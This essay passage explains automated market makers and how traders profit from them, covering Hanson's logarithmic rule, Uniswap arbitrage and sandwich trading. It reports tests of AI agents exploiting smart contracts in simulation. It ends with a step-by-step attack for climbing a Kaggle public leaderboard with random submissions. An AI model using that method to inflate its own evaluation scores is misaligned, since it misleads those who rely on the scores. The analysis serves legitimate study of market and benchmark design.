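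Eleven days earlier, Mike Linksvayer, whose charts McCluskey used, had taken a more favourable view in his blog's *Archive for November, 2008*. He wrote that the debt and troop contracts seemed informative because they had consistently pointed to less new debt and fewer troops under a Democrat. He treated the early September reversal as a brief exception and attributed it to slow adjustment after McCain rose in the polls. I find McCluskey's reading more convincing, because the same slow adjustment could have produced the pattern during the rest of the campaign, when the odds favoured Obama.

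McCluskey's verdict did not cover all six contracts. The bond contract showed no expected effect, which could mean that there was none or that traders had too little incentive to look for one. The oil contract was more promising. In September its price implied that an Obama victory would lower oil prices, and he thought people should have taken this seriously. But by polling day the election was no longer close, so the actual movement in oil prices was weak evidence of whether the prediction was right.

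### Following the election odds

A trader who estimated that they had accounted for about a third of the volume in these markets said they could consistently sell the two non-Democratic contracts at or above the price of a McCain victory, without paying fees. With such an easy trade available, the trader had little reason to work out how many troops McCain would keep in Iraq. They usually stopped selling once the price was a point or two below McCain's, and thought the few other participants did much the same. Some of the subsidy therefore went to people for noticing that the program's prices had not kept up with the election.

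A commenter named Jason suggested having the program watch the presidential market and adjust its prices automatically. It would set an implied price, say 63 for troops under a Democrat, and multiply it by the current chance of a Democratic victory. Traders could then no longer profit just because the odds had changed. McCluskey replied that he should have thought of this, but that it might become hard to work out how much the program could lose. Jason conceded that the losses would no longer have a strict limit, but argued that with some care the expected loss should be no worse.

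## Market makers whose losses are bounded by a formula

The Intrade program used an early pricing algorithm by Robin Hanson that changed prices in steps and handled one contract at a time. Hanson later published a smooth version for any number of outcomes, the logarithmic market scoring rule. A program that follows this rule always offers to trade, with any number of people, and cannot lose more than an amount its owner sets at the start. By 2012 the rule was the de facto standard for subsidised prediction markets, according to *A Bayesian Market Maker* by Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues.

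### From paying a forecaster to selling shares

The rule grew out of a way to pay a single forecaster. She states a probability r that some event will happen. Her score is b ln(r) if it happens and b ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, where b is a positive number that scales the score. (Both scores are negative, so the payer adds a fixed sum.) She gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If b is 100 and she believes the chance is 70 per cent, her expected score is −61 if she says 70 per cent and −76 if she says 90 per cent.

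A payer who scored a hundred forecasters separately would owe a hundred scores and still have no agreed probability. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes a market in which they share one score instead. The market displays a current probability, and anyone may change it. Whoever changes it receives the score for the new probability and pays the score for the old one. Each forecaster therefore pays the score owed to the previous one, and the patron who funds the market pays only the difference between the scores for the last and first probabilities.

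The same rule can run as a shop that sells shares, which Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, consider the most natural way to program it. Each outcome has its own share, which pays $1 if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the numbers of shares the program has sold. The program works out every charge from one cost function:

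C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

A trader who changes the quantities from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). If that is negative, the program pays the trader. The price of a share is the rate at which C rises as the program sells more of it, in other words the derivative of C:

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

The prices always add up to 1, so people can read them as probabilities.

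### A market with b = 100

For a yes-or-no question with b set at 100, both shares start at $0.50 and C starts at 100 ln 2, or 69.315. A trader who buys 50 "yes" shares raises C to 97.408 and pays the difference, $28.09, or about 56 cents a share. The price of "yes" is now 0.62. If the answer is yes, the trader collects $50, a profit of $21.91, which is also what the scoring version pays for moving the probability from 0.50 to 0.62.

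The program's loss grows as traders buy more of the winning share, but more and more slowly:

| "Yes" shares sold | Traders have paid | Price of "yes" | Program's loss if the answer is yes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | $28.09 | 0.62 | $21.91 |
| 100 | $62.01 | 0.73 | $37.99 |
| 200 | $143.38 | 0.88 | $56.62 |
| 500 | $431.36 | 0.993 | $68.64 |
| 1,000 | $930.69 | 0.99995 | $69.31 |

By the last row of the table, the program is selling shares for almost exactly their payout, so further sales add almost nothing to its loss. The total loss can never reach 100 ln 2, which is a fraction of a cent more than the table's last figure.

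For any number of outcomes n, C starts at b ln n because all n terms in its sum equal 1. If outcome i occurs, the program pays out qᵢ dollars and has taken in C(q) − b ln n, so its loss is qᵢ − C(q) + b ln n. The sum inside C contains e^(qᵢ/b) and other positive terms, so C(q) is always greater than qᵢ and the loss is less than b ln n. With the same b, a market with 365 outcomes, one for each day of the year, could lose up to $590.

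This assumes equal starting prices. If the owner starts an outcome at a price of 0.01 and it happens, the program can lose $460.52. A loss that large should be rare if the starting price was sensible. Hanson (2007) showed in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that if the owner's starting probabilities are right, the expected loss is at most b times their entropy, a measure of how uncertain they are. Here that limit is $5.60.

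### Cycles of trades

If the trader with 50 shares sells them straight back, C falls from 97.408 to 69.315 and the trader gets back the $28.09 they paid. Buying the shares in two lots of 25 costs $13.28 and then $14.81, which also adds up to $28.09. The cost of any series of trades depends only on the starting and ending quantities, so a series that ends where it began produces no net gain or loss.

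Timber Hill's program lacked this path independence and lost money to cycles despite its spread. Hanson's rule has it, so cycles can't drain money from the rule even though it charges no spread on very small trades. Rules that don't use logarithms can also be path independent. Li and Vaughan, in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers*, restate a theorem of Abernethy and colleagues that a market is path independent if and only if some cost function sets its charges.

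Path independence doesn't limit the loss by itself. A program that sold every "yes" share for 50 cents, whatever the demand, would be path independent, with the cost function C = q/2. Nobody could make money from it by buying shares and selling them back. But somebody who knew the answer was "yes" could buy a million shares and make half a million dollars. The logarithmic rule avoids this because its price approaches $1 quickly enough to keep the total loss finite.

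A trader can still profit from a round trip if someone else moves the price in the meantime. Suppose a second trader buys another 50 shares, for $33.92, before the first one sells. The first trader then receives $33.92 for shares that cost $28.09. The program is no worse off than if only the second trader had bought 50 shares, for $28.09. The first trader's gain of $5.83 comes from the second, who paid that much more.

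### Smaller losses or steadier prices

The number b also controls how far each trade moves the price. For two outcomes, differentiating the price of "yes" with respect to the number of "yes" shares sold gives

dp/dq = p(1 − p)/b

This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1/(4b). With b = 100, one share can move the price by at most a quarter of a cent.

The worst loss is b ln 2 and the greatest sensitivity is 1/(4b), so their product is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, whatever b is. An owner who wants to halve the possible loss has to double the sensitivity. At b = 10, the program can lose at most $6.93, but a single share can move the price by about 2.5 cents. At b = 1,000, it can lose up to $693.15, and a share moves the price by at most 0.025 cents.

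As on Intrade, low liquidity makes prices volatile and high liquidity makes them expensive to correct. The owner has to choose the liquidity parameter b before knowing how many people will trade. Brahma and colleagues note that practitioners regard setting it as something of a "black art".

A different formula can bring the product below 0.173, but not by much. Chen and Pennock studied all smooth cost functions that treat the outcomes alike and start from equal prices, and found that with two outcomes the product cannot fall below 1/8, or 0.125. A program reaches this floor by raising the price by the same amount for each share it sells. With the same greatest sensitivity as the logarithmic rule at b = 100, it could lose at most $50 instead of $69.31.

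The saving comes with a drawback at extreme prices. The straight-line price reaches $1 after 200 net purchases, and nobody has a reason to buy after that, whereas the price under the logarithmic rule would still be 88 cents. Chen and Pennock also proved that no market maker in this class can have less sensitive prices than another at every point if both have the same limit on losses. A designer can choose whether to keep the price steady near even odds or near certainty, but it will then be more sensitive elsewhere.

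### Rounding and other gaps between the formula and the program

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the coding error that exhausted the Intrade program's credit had already shown how much can depend on details outside the formula. Rounding is the simplest example. If a program sells hundredths of a share and rounds every charge to the nearest cent, then at a price of 40 cents a share, a hundredth costs 0.4 cents, which rounds to zero. A script could repeatedly buy a hundred of these for free and sell the whole share back for 40 cents.

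*Hanson's Automated Market Maker* describes the rules Microsoft's implementation uses to prevent this. The program treats the number of shares as the basic quantity. It rounds the shares down and the cost up when a trader buys, and rounds the shares up and the payment down when a trader sells. In the example above, each hundredth of a share would then cost a full cent, and the hundred pieces would cost $1.

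The same article works through a sales-forecasting market with four outcomes, shares that pay $100, and 20 traders with $10,000 of play money each. The designers chose b so that if everyone bet everything on one outcome, its price would rise from $25 to $99, which gives a b of about 463. One trader spends $5,000 on a single outcome, receives 174.004846 shares and sells them all back for $4,999.999916. The trader makes no profit from the two trades and loses a negligible $0.000084.

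A market maker that estimates its prices is harder to protect. Hanson wanted people to bet on combinations of events, such as a war given a fall in national income. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers, too many for the computers of 2003 to price exactly. A program could estimate the prices, but a trader who noticed that it regularly overpriced certain combinations could bet against them and take the opposite bets on the underlying events. Hanson considered accepting only bets that the program could price exactly. He also suggested running several overlapping market makers, each with exact prices. Traders could profit from differences between those prices, but only up to the sum of the market makers' individual loss limits.

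The proof also assumes that traders pay what they owe. Otherwise, a trader can collect on winning bets and disappear after losing ones, which Hanson called "heads I win, tails I'm bankrupt." The program therefore has to check before each trade that the trader can cover the worst outcome. This is easy when traders put up cash but can be difficult when they offer earlier bets as security.

### Losing to people who know more

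Even a flawless implementation will usually lose money to well-informed traders, because the subsidy is meant to pay them, as it was on Intrade. The formula bases the payment on how far traders move the price of the correct outcome. If that price rises from 0.50 to 0.88, the patron in the b = 100 market pays $56.62. If traders leave it at 0.50, the patron pays nothing but also gains no information. If they push it down to 0.10, the market maker makes $160.94 from traders who were wrong.

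There is some evidence that the money goes to informed traders. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites work by Bossaerts and colleagues on real prediction markets that used the logarithmic rule. Only a small minority of participants traded as if they had information. Only they earned the profits that informed traders should earn, and markets that included them forecast better than markets without them.

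Galanis's own experiment shows that a subsidy does not guarantee a good forecast. In January 2026 Galanis ran 1,772 markets in which three AI models traded against the logarithmic rule. Each model had private clues, which together settled a yes-or-no question. The markets had four levels of difficulty. The median price of the right answer was almost 1 in the two easiest set-ups and 0.73 in the third. It was 0.50 in the hardest, where each trader had to work out what the others were inferring from one another's trades. Models that were at the frontier in April did better in the three easier set-ups but not in the hardest.

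A market maker with a fixed formula may also attract more informed traders when it has competition. The largest prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, use order books, where anyone can post an offer and nobody has to keep quoting. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) models an order book and a logarithmic market maker covering the same event. In the model, traders who post offers on the order book avoid prices that the next piece of news could make wrong. Informed traders therefore go to the market maker, which has to trade with them.

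This result is theoretical. The paper's trading data come from Polymarket, where no automated market maker ran alongside the order book, so they cannot show which venue informed traders would choose. Still, the result gives a patron good reason to treat the worst-case loss as money they may actually lose.

### Bluffing

The formula limits the market maker's losses, but traders can still deceive one another. *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, by Chen, Reeves and colleagues, analyses a small game in which two traders, Alice and Bob, each see one coin toss and then bet on whether both coins came up heads. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again.

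With fair coins and b = 100, the price of "both heads" starts at 0.25. Alice sees tails, so she knows the answer is no. If she honestly moves the price to zero, she earns $28.77.

She could instead raise it to 0.50, as though she had seen heads. If Bob has heads and trusts her, he will be certain the answer is yes. Say he takes the price to 0.99, and Alice then takes it to zero. She has lost $40.55 on the bluff and made $460.52 on the correction, a profit of $419.97. Bob has lost $391.20. The market maker has paid out the difference, $28.77, which is what it would have paid if Alice had been honest.

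Bob should expect this. Chen and colleagues found an equilibrium for a version in which Alice's first move must either be honest or imitate heads. With fair coins, she imitates heads a third of the time regardless of what she saw, and Bob, if he has heads himself, moves the price only to 0.75. So Alice still bluffs some of the time even when everyone expects it, and the price after her first trade may mislead anyone who reads it.

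Whether traders can profit from bluffing depends on how their information is related. Chen and colleagues proved that if the traders' clues are independent once the true answer is known, as when two people make separate, error-prone measurements of the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which everybody trades honestly at the first opportunity. The clues in the coin game are not independent in this way. Once somebody announces that the two coins were not both heads, Alice's coin must be tails if Bob's is heads.

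### Changing b while the market is open

The right b depends on how many people trade, but Hanson (2009) warned in *On Market Maker Functions* that if the program adjusts b, traders who can predict the changes may be able to take unlimited amounts from it. They move the price a long way when b is low and the move is cheap, then collect a larger reward for moving it back when b is higher.

Consider a program that sets b at 10 overnight, when few people are trading, and at 100 during the day. It keeps the price the same at each switch. A trader who has no idea whether the event will happen makes four moves over two nights and the days that follow them:

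| Move | b | Result if the event happens | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Night: 0.50 to 0.90 | 10 | +5.88 | −16.09 |
| Day: 0.90 to 0.50 | 100 | −58.78 | +160.94 |
| Night: 0.50 to 0.10 | 10 | −16.09 | +5.88 |
| Day: 0.10 to 0.50 | 100 | +160.94 | −58.78 |
| Total | | +91.95 | +91.95 |

The trader gains $91.95 whatever happens, and the price is back at 0.50. Each setting strictly limits losses when used alone, but the combination lets a trader take a guaranteed profit again and again. Another trader might prevent this by correcting the price before morning, but a market quiet enough to need a lower b at night may have no one else trading.

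Microsoft's designers raised b as more money came into some of their markets. They made the changes small and infrequent, mainly so that traders would not feel the market was changing radically. In their article, they describe how to hold prices steady during a change and note that a larger b increases the possible loss.

A safer way to let liquidity adapt is to write the change into the cost function. Li and Vaughan describe a design by Othman and colleagues in which b grows in proportion to the total number of shares sold. Its charges still come from a single function of the quantities, so the order of purchases doesn't change the total charge. However, traders may only buy. To exit a "yes" position, a trader has to buy "no" shares, and because the prices add up to more than $1, the pair costs more than it will pay out.

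Li and Vaughan show that in any market with adaptive liquidity in their framework, traders cannot always move prices to match their beliefs. Different beliefs can therefore be consistent with the same prices, which makes the prices less informative as forecasts.

### A market maker that learns

A human market maker who kept losing to buyers would conclude that the price was too low. For a purchase of a given size at a given starting price, the logarithmic rule raises the price by the same amount whether the purchase is the first of the day or the twentieth in a row. Brahma and colleagues built the Bayesian Market Maker, a program that learns from its trades, and compared it with the fixed rule.

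Their program estimates the share's value on a scale from 0 to 100 and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. It quotes a wide spread when it is uncertain and a narrow one when it isn't. A trader who asks to buy sees a price and can accept or cancel. The program updates its estimate either way, because accepting suggests that the trader values the share at more than the quoted price, and cancelling suggests a value between the current estimate and the quote.

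In an earlier version of this method, the program's uncertainty became so small after many trades that it barely reacted when the true value suddenly changed. The new program therefore checks whether its last few trades would have been more likely if its uncertainty had been twice as large. If so, as is usually the case after a long run of buyers, it doubles its uncertainty and moves its prices faster.

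The researchers first ran 1,000 simulated markets of 200 steps each. At every step, the true value had a one per cent chance of jumping. A trader then arrived with a noisy estimate of the value and bought if the estimate was above the current price, or sold if it was below. With b set to 125, the logarithmic rule could lose at most 8,664. The researchers chose this setting to give the two programs roughly equal spreads when the jumps were moderate.

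| | Bayesian, moderate jumps | Fixed rule, moderate jumps | Bayesian, uniform jumps | Fixed rule, uniform jumps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average profit | 2,081 | −2,457 | 603 | −1,898 |
| Worst loss | 9,480 | 8,662 | 50,184 | 8,384 |
| Typical pricing error | 2.92 | 5.38 | 8.78 | 10.79 |

With uniform jumps, the true value could land anywhere between 0 and 100. The learning program still made money on average and priced the share more accurately, but its worst loss was six times that of the fixed rule. The simulated traders bought and sold on their own valuations and did not try to exploit the program, so the 50,184 figure is a poor guide to how much a determined opponent could have taken.

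Brahma and colleagues also tested the programs on people. Groups of 9 to 17 participants watched a ball move at random on a screen and traded in two markets at once, one on how often the ball reached the right edge before the left, the other on how often it reached the bottom before the top. Each program ran one market, and even the person in charge of the session didn't know which. The learning program did better in five of the six experiments, with profits of about 4,000 to 47,000, while the logarithmic rule lost money in all six.

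About 30,000 of the largest profit came from a single participant who was willing to buy at 100. In the remaining experiment, the learning program lost 10,589 and the fixed rule lost 2,619. The true value was about 19, well below the opening price of 50, and participants had to sell shares from their initial allotment to bring the price down. They sold slowly, and the program learned the wrong value from them.

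Larger losses occurred when the researchers replaced people with ten trading programs, some following information about the value and others following price trends. In one mix of these programs, the Bayesian Market Maker averaged a profit of 25,223 over 1,500 runs but lost 689,536 in the worst of them. Under the same conditions, the logarithmic rule averaged a loss of 2,313 and never lost more than its limit of 10,397. The Bayesian Market Maker is therefore the better choice only for an owner who can afford an occasional very large loss.

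The evidence on deliberate manipulation is mixed. Brahma and colleagues report that many participants tried to manipulate a longer-running market on instructor ratings and failed to exploit the program. They also say that more work is needed to determine when the program suffers high losses, so that manipulators cannot create those conditions on purpose. Its price depends on the history of trades as well as the number of shares sold, so it lacks the path independence that would rule out a profitable cycle of trades. A run of one-sided trades makes the price easier to move and a calmer period makes it harder again, which is the kind of predictable change that Hanson warned about. The wider spread in uncertain periods makes exploiting this change more expensive, but nobody has proved that the spread always makes it unprofitable.

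An owner could shut the learning program down after it had lost a set amount, but the program would then stop making a market, as the Intrade program did. Hanson preferred to let both kinds of program trade on the same exchange. A simple program with a proven loss limit would always be there to trade with, and other people could run more ambitious programs at their own risk, under closer supervision.

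## Blockchain exchanges that price by a constant formula

Cryptocurrency exchanges such as Uniswap use formulas similar to those of prediction markets, but they trade currencies, have no closing date, and use money deposited by members of the public. Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, proved that an exchange of this type can be converted into a prediction market with a cost function, and back again. The exchanges handle much larger sums than prediction markets do. Uniswap alone has handled more than $4.4 trillion of trades, according to *Not All LPs Are Equal* (Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

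Each exchange is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain such as Ethereum. Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, point out that Uniswap's second version has under a thousand lines of public code, and that nobody, including its developers, can change the code once it is on the blockchain. The exchange is therefore about as fixed as a counterparty can be, and traders can read its rule, as they could on Intrade.

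### A pool of ether and dollars

Anyone can deposit a pair of currencies in a pool. These depositors, called liquidity providers, share the fees traders pay. Under the usual pricing rule, called the constant product, a trade must leave the product of the pool's two currency amounts unchanged.

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 200,000 dollars (in practice, tokens that track the dollar) and charges no fees. The product of the holdings is 20 million, and the price for a very small purchase is their ratio, $2,000 per ether.

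Now suppose the price on a large conventional exchange rises to $2,205. The pool still sells ether starting at $2,000, because its formula doesn't use prices from other exchanges. An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences between markets, pays in $10,000 and takes out 4.76 ether. The pool now holds 95.24 ether and $210,000, which again multiply to 20 million, and its price is $2,205. The arbitrageur sells the ether on the other exchange for $10,500, making a $500 profit. At the new price, the pool's holdings are worth $420,000, compared with $420,500 if nobody had traded.

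Park (2022) shows in *Conceptual Flaws of Decentralized Automated Market Making* that the constant product formula is path independent, so the Oslo trick would not work on it. The arbitrageur made money only because the price had moved elsewhere.

As in Hanson's markets, though, a trader can profit at the expense of someone who buys between the trader's own purchase and sale, and on a public blockchain traders can often see one another's pending orders. Park describes a pool in February 2022 where a trader could have made $1,639 before fees by buying 100 ether just before another person bought 100 ether and selling just after. Fees of 0.3 per cent on the two trades would have been about $1,870, more than the gain, but much lower fees would have left a profit. Sadeghi and colleagues found that such "sandwich" trading made up more than half the volume in two Ethereum pools that charged 0.01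 per cent.

### Loss-versus-rebalancing

If the outside price falls back to $2,000, an arbitrageur can buy 4.76 ether elsewhere for $9,524, sell it to the pool for $10,000 and gain $476. The pool again holds 100 ether and $200,000, so it seems to have lost nothing, which is why people in the industry call the earlier $500 an "impermanent loss."

Milionis and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison. They instead compare the pool with an investor who starts with the same holdings and always buys and sells the same amounts of ether as the pool, but at the outside price. This investor would have sold 4.76 ether for $10,500, bought it back for $9,524, and ended up $976 ahead of the pool. This gap is called the loss-versus-rebalancing. Without fees, it never shrinks and equals what arbitrageurs earn from movements in the outside price.

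The size of the loss follows from the formula. When the price rises by a small fraction r, the pool sells about r/2 of its ether. Ether makes up half of the pool's value, so the sale is worth r/4 of the pool. The average sale price is halfway between the old price and the new one, which costs the pool r/2 of what it sells. Multiplying r/4 by r/2 gives r²/8. If σ is the daily volatility, the standard deviation of daily price changes, these losses add up to

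expected loss per day = (σ²/8) × pool value

With a daily volatility of 5 per cent, the pool loses about 0.03 per cent of its value a day, or $125 on $400,000. Doubling the volatility quadruples the loss. A fee of 0.3 per cent would cover the $125 if people traded about a tenth of the pool's value every day.

Uniswap's third version lets providers restrict their money to a chosen range of prices. A provider can then offer the same depth of trading with a smaller deposit, but the loss in dollars stays the same while the price is within the range. Narrowing the range therefore increases the loss as a share of the deposit, without limit. A provider can't lose more than the deposit outright, but loss-versus-rebalancing can exceed the deposit because it also counts gains the provider missed.

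### What pools have lost

Fees have sometimes more than covered the loss to arbitrageurs. Milionis and colleagues studied the main ether–dollar pool on Uniswap v2 from August 2021 to July 2022, when it held between $100 million and $300 million. Fees minus loss-versus-rebalancing came to 8.16 per cent a year. Providers who did not hedge still lost 6.2 per cent because the price of ether fell. Changes in ether's price accounted for 99.991 per cent of the variance in their returns, so a provider could easily fail to notice if losses to arbitrageurs exceeded fees.

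Sadeghi and colleagues, several of whom work at Uniswap Labs, measured results from February to November 2025. They compared the price of each trade, fees included, with the price on the Binance exchange 15 seconds later. Leaving out the pools that charged 0.01 per cent, their results divide as follows:

| Uniswap version | Fee | Pools studied | Pools that lost money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second | 0.3% | 5 | 0 |
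| Third | 0.05% | 11 | 9 |
| Third | 0.3% | 4 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.05% | 10 | 10 |
| Fourth | 0.3% | 4 | 3 |

The largest loss was $5.39 million, in an ether–dollar pool on Ethereum that charged a 0.05 per cent fee. That is only 1.15 cents for every $100 traded. The loss fell unevenly, because some providers add money just before a trade and withdraw it seconds later. Excluding them, the loss was 1.51 cents per $100. Many of the estimates for individual pools are too noisy to distinguish from zero, so the pattern across pools is better evidence than any single estimate.

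*Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 19 arbitrage operations took $233.8 million from exchanges on Ethereum between August 2023 and March 2025. They made 7.2 million trades, for an average of about $32 each. Three of the 19 took roughly three-quarters of the money. The arbitrageurs could not keep all of it, because they pay the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks to put their trades first.

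*Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai, 2026) examines an $86 million constant-product pool over 17 days in September 2025. A standard model, in which prices move smoothly, predicted arbitrage profits of $48 a day. The paper's own model, which allows sudden price jumps, predicted $1,454 a day. Ether made such a jump on 9 December 2024, rising from $3,542 to $3,640 in one second. Even the higher prediction is small compared with the pool's income. Trades that the paper's data did not identify as arbitrage came to about $4.5 million a day, and at 0.3 per cent they would have paid about $13,000 in fees.

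### Why nobody can patch it

Timber Hill and McCluskey could change their programs once traders had exposed a flaw, but a constant-product pool has no such flaw to correct. Its formula required it to sell 4.76 ether for $10,000, and it will make the same kind of sale after the next price rise. Its designers could have calculated the loss before anyone deposited money.

The trades that cost the pool money also correct its price. Without arbitrageurs, the pool would keep offering ether starting at $2,000 while it sold for $2,205 elsewhere, and the next buyer to notice would take the same bargain. In effect, the pool pays the arbitrageur $500 to update its price. That may be too much, since anyone can look up the value of ether for free, but the contract cannot get that value unless someone supplies it.

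Providers could in theory withdraw their money before the arbitrageur arrives. According to work by Capponi and Jia, summarised in *Optimal Fees for Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers* (Campbell, Bergault and colleagues, 2025), they don't do this enough because a provider who withdraws pays the whole cost of doing so, while all the providers share the loss from arbitrage.

### Fees, fixed and variable

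With a fee of 0.3 per cent, the outside price can move from $2,000 to about $2,006 before arbitrage is worthwhile. But the fee also makes the pool's price less accurate, as work cited by Adadurov and colleagues shows.

Fees reduce arbitrage losses substantially when prices move gradually. Nezlobin and Tassy (2025), in *Loss-Versus-Rebalancing under Deterministic and Generalized block-times*, derived a formula for these losses when the blockchain processes trades in batches at regular intervals. With 5 per cent daily volatility and a batch every 12 seconds, as on Ethereum, a 0.3 per cent fee leaves arbitrageurs about 10 per cent of what they would earn without fees, and a 0.05 per cent fee leaves them about 41 per cent. But the formula assumes that prices don't jump. In the example where the price jumps from $2,000 to $2,205, a 0.3 per cent fee reduces the arbitrageur's gain only from $500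 to about $470.

A higher fee also drives away the customers whose fees pay for the losses. Campbell and colleagues simulated a pool using actual ether prices from January 2025. After hedging, the pool lost money with a fee of 0.3 per cent but made money with one of 0.054 per cent, slightly less than the estimated cost of trading on Binance.

This seems to contradict the 2025 measurements, in which the 0.3 per cent pools mostly did better. The difference probably depends largely on how carefully real traders compare prices. In the simulation, traders always choose the cheaper exchange, and the 0.3 per cent pool attracts about 210 ether of trading a day, compared with about 750 for the real pool. Campbell and colleagues think some people may use the pool whatever it charges, but say that adding such traders would not change their main conclusion. The measurements also don't isolate the effect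 of fees, because the pools differ in design too. Still, a provider choosing among the pools that existed in 2025 would have done better to follow the measurements.

The simulations give a stronger reason to raise the fee in a crisis. In ordinary conditions, a constant fee of around 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of trading elsewhere did nearly as well as the best possible fee. When volatility was very high compared with ordinary demand, every fee low enough to attract trade lost money, and the best choice was a fee so high that trading stopped. Campbell and colleagues therefore favour a fee that jumps once volatility passes a threshold, though they did not try this rule on a live pool. In their January test, even the low-fee pool lost money during a burst of volatility between days 18 and 20.

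### Auctions for the right to trade first

If arbitrageurs are going to make $500, they should be willing to pay nearly that much for the exclusive right to do so. In *am-AMM*, Adams, Reynolds and colleagues (2024) propose auctioning the job of managing a pool. The winner sets and collects the fees, and can profit from price movements too small for anyone else to exploit. The winning bids go to the liquidity providers. Adams and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such a pool would attract more money than any pool with a fixed fee.

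The best evidence on how bidders behave comes from another auction, Timeboost. Arbitrum, a faster network built on Ethereum, uses it to sell a short head start in trading. A later version of *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025) puts the proceeds at about $7.1 million. The money went to the organisation that governs Arbitrum, not to the liquidity providers whose pools the winners traded against.

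In late February 2026 one bidder, Kairos, came to dominate the bidding, and the average price of a round fell from roughly $10–30 to $5.65. Arbitrage profits are also hard to forecast. According to *TimeBoost* (2025), bids followed average profits over longer periods reasonably well but were a very noisy guide to profits in the next minute. A pool that sold its arbitrage in advance could therefore receive much less than it was worth, especially with only one serious bidder.

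### A cost that moves but does not disappear

Changing the pricing formula cannot remove the problem. Traders get worse prices on larger orders, and providers lose money compared with leaving it untouched. Engel and Herlihy (2021), in *Loss and Slippage in Networks of Automated Market Makers*, concluded that a designer can shift these costs between the two groups but never fully eliminate them.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the pool sold all its ether at a flat $2,000. Large orders would then cost no more per ether than small ones, which traders would like. But when the outside price reached $2,205, an arbitrageur would buy all 100 ether, and the providers would lose $20,500 instead of $500. A formula that raises the price more steeply protects the providers by giving every large customer a worse price.

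Engel and Herlihy also proved that, for formulas that can reach any exchange rate, limiting the size of a trade does not limit the provider's loss on it. The loss from a trade of fixed size grows without bound as the pool runs out of one currency. They left fees out of the analysis. Fees and auctions can return some of the money to providers, but that money comes from traders or arbitrageurs.

### AI agents and flaws in smart contracts

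Some smart contracts contain mistakes that can cause sudden, total losses. In December 2025 Anthropic reported testing whether AI agents could find and exploit such mistakes on simulated copies of blockchains, where no real money could move. On contracts that thieves had attacked after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced attacks that would have taken up to $4.6 million.

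The researchers also gave two of the models 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in the simulation, and running GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476. That is barely a profit, but such searches get cheaper as models improve. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published a similar benchmark, EVMbench, on which GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 72 per cent at exploiting flaws, compared with about 32 per cent for GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now.

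A developer can run the same search before putting a contract on the blockchain, while they can still correct the code. The search could find no flaws in a constant-product pool, and the pool could still sell ether too cheaply the next time the price rose.

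## Public leaderboards in machine learning competitions

In a machine learning competition, the fixed counterparty is a scoring program that compares each entry with a hidden list of correct answers. Every score it returns reveals a little information about those answers, so a contestant who submits enough entries can use the scores to climb the public ranking without getting better at the task.

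On Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, contestants download a training set that includes the correct answers, called labels, and a test set that doesn't. An entry is a list of predicted labels for the whole test set. Kaggle scores each entry on one part of the test set and immediately shows the score on a public leaderboard. It hides the scores on the rest until the competition ends, and only those hidden scores determine who wins.

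Someone who games the public leaderboard therefore doesn't win the prize. But the inflated scores mislead other contestants, who use the leaderboard to judge which of their ideas work and whether to keep competing.

### Random guesses and a majority vote

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. For yes-or-no labels, it has four steps:

1. Fill in several hundred entries by tossing a coin for every label.
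2. Submit them and note their public scores.
3. Keep the entries that got at least half the labels right.
4. For each label, submit the answer that most of the kept entries give.

The attack works better if the contestant inverts low-scoring entries instead of discarding them, as in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015). Flipping every answer in an entry that is 49 per cent right makes it 51 per cent right.

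Suppose 4,000 labels count towards the public score. A random entry gets 2,000 of them right on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. After the contestant flips every answer in the entries that score below half, the average entry gets about 2,025 right, so each of its answers has about a 50.6 per cent chance of being correct. For n labels, this advantage over a coin toss is about 0.4/√n.

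Now take a single label and 400 entries. On average 202.5 of the 400 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is then right about 60 per cent of the time, which is also the final entry's public accuracy. With k entries, the expected surplus of right votes grows in proportion to k, but the random variation grows only with √k. As long as k is much smaller than n, this gives

public accuracy ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) √(k/n)

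Quadrupling the number of guesses roughly doubles the gain, so 1,600 guesses would reach about 69 per cent. In Zheng's simulation with 1,000 labels, the score rose from 50 to about 80 per cent within 1,000 submissions, in line with this calculation.

The same entry gets 50 per cent on the final set, because the contestant decided which entries to invert using only scores on the public labels. On the other labels, every entry is still a series of coin tosses, and so is the majority vote. The contestant doesn't need to know which labels are public.

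Rounding the scores does little to prevent the attack. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack works as long as each reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one. For 4,000 labels, that margin is about 1.6 percentage points, far larger than the error introduced by Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places.

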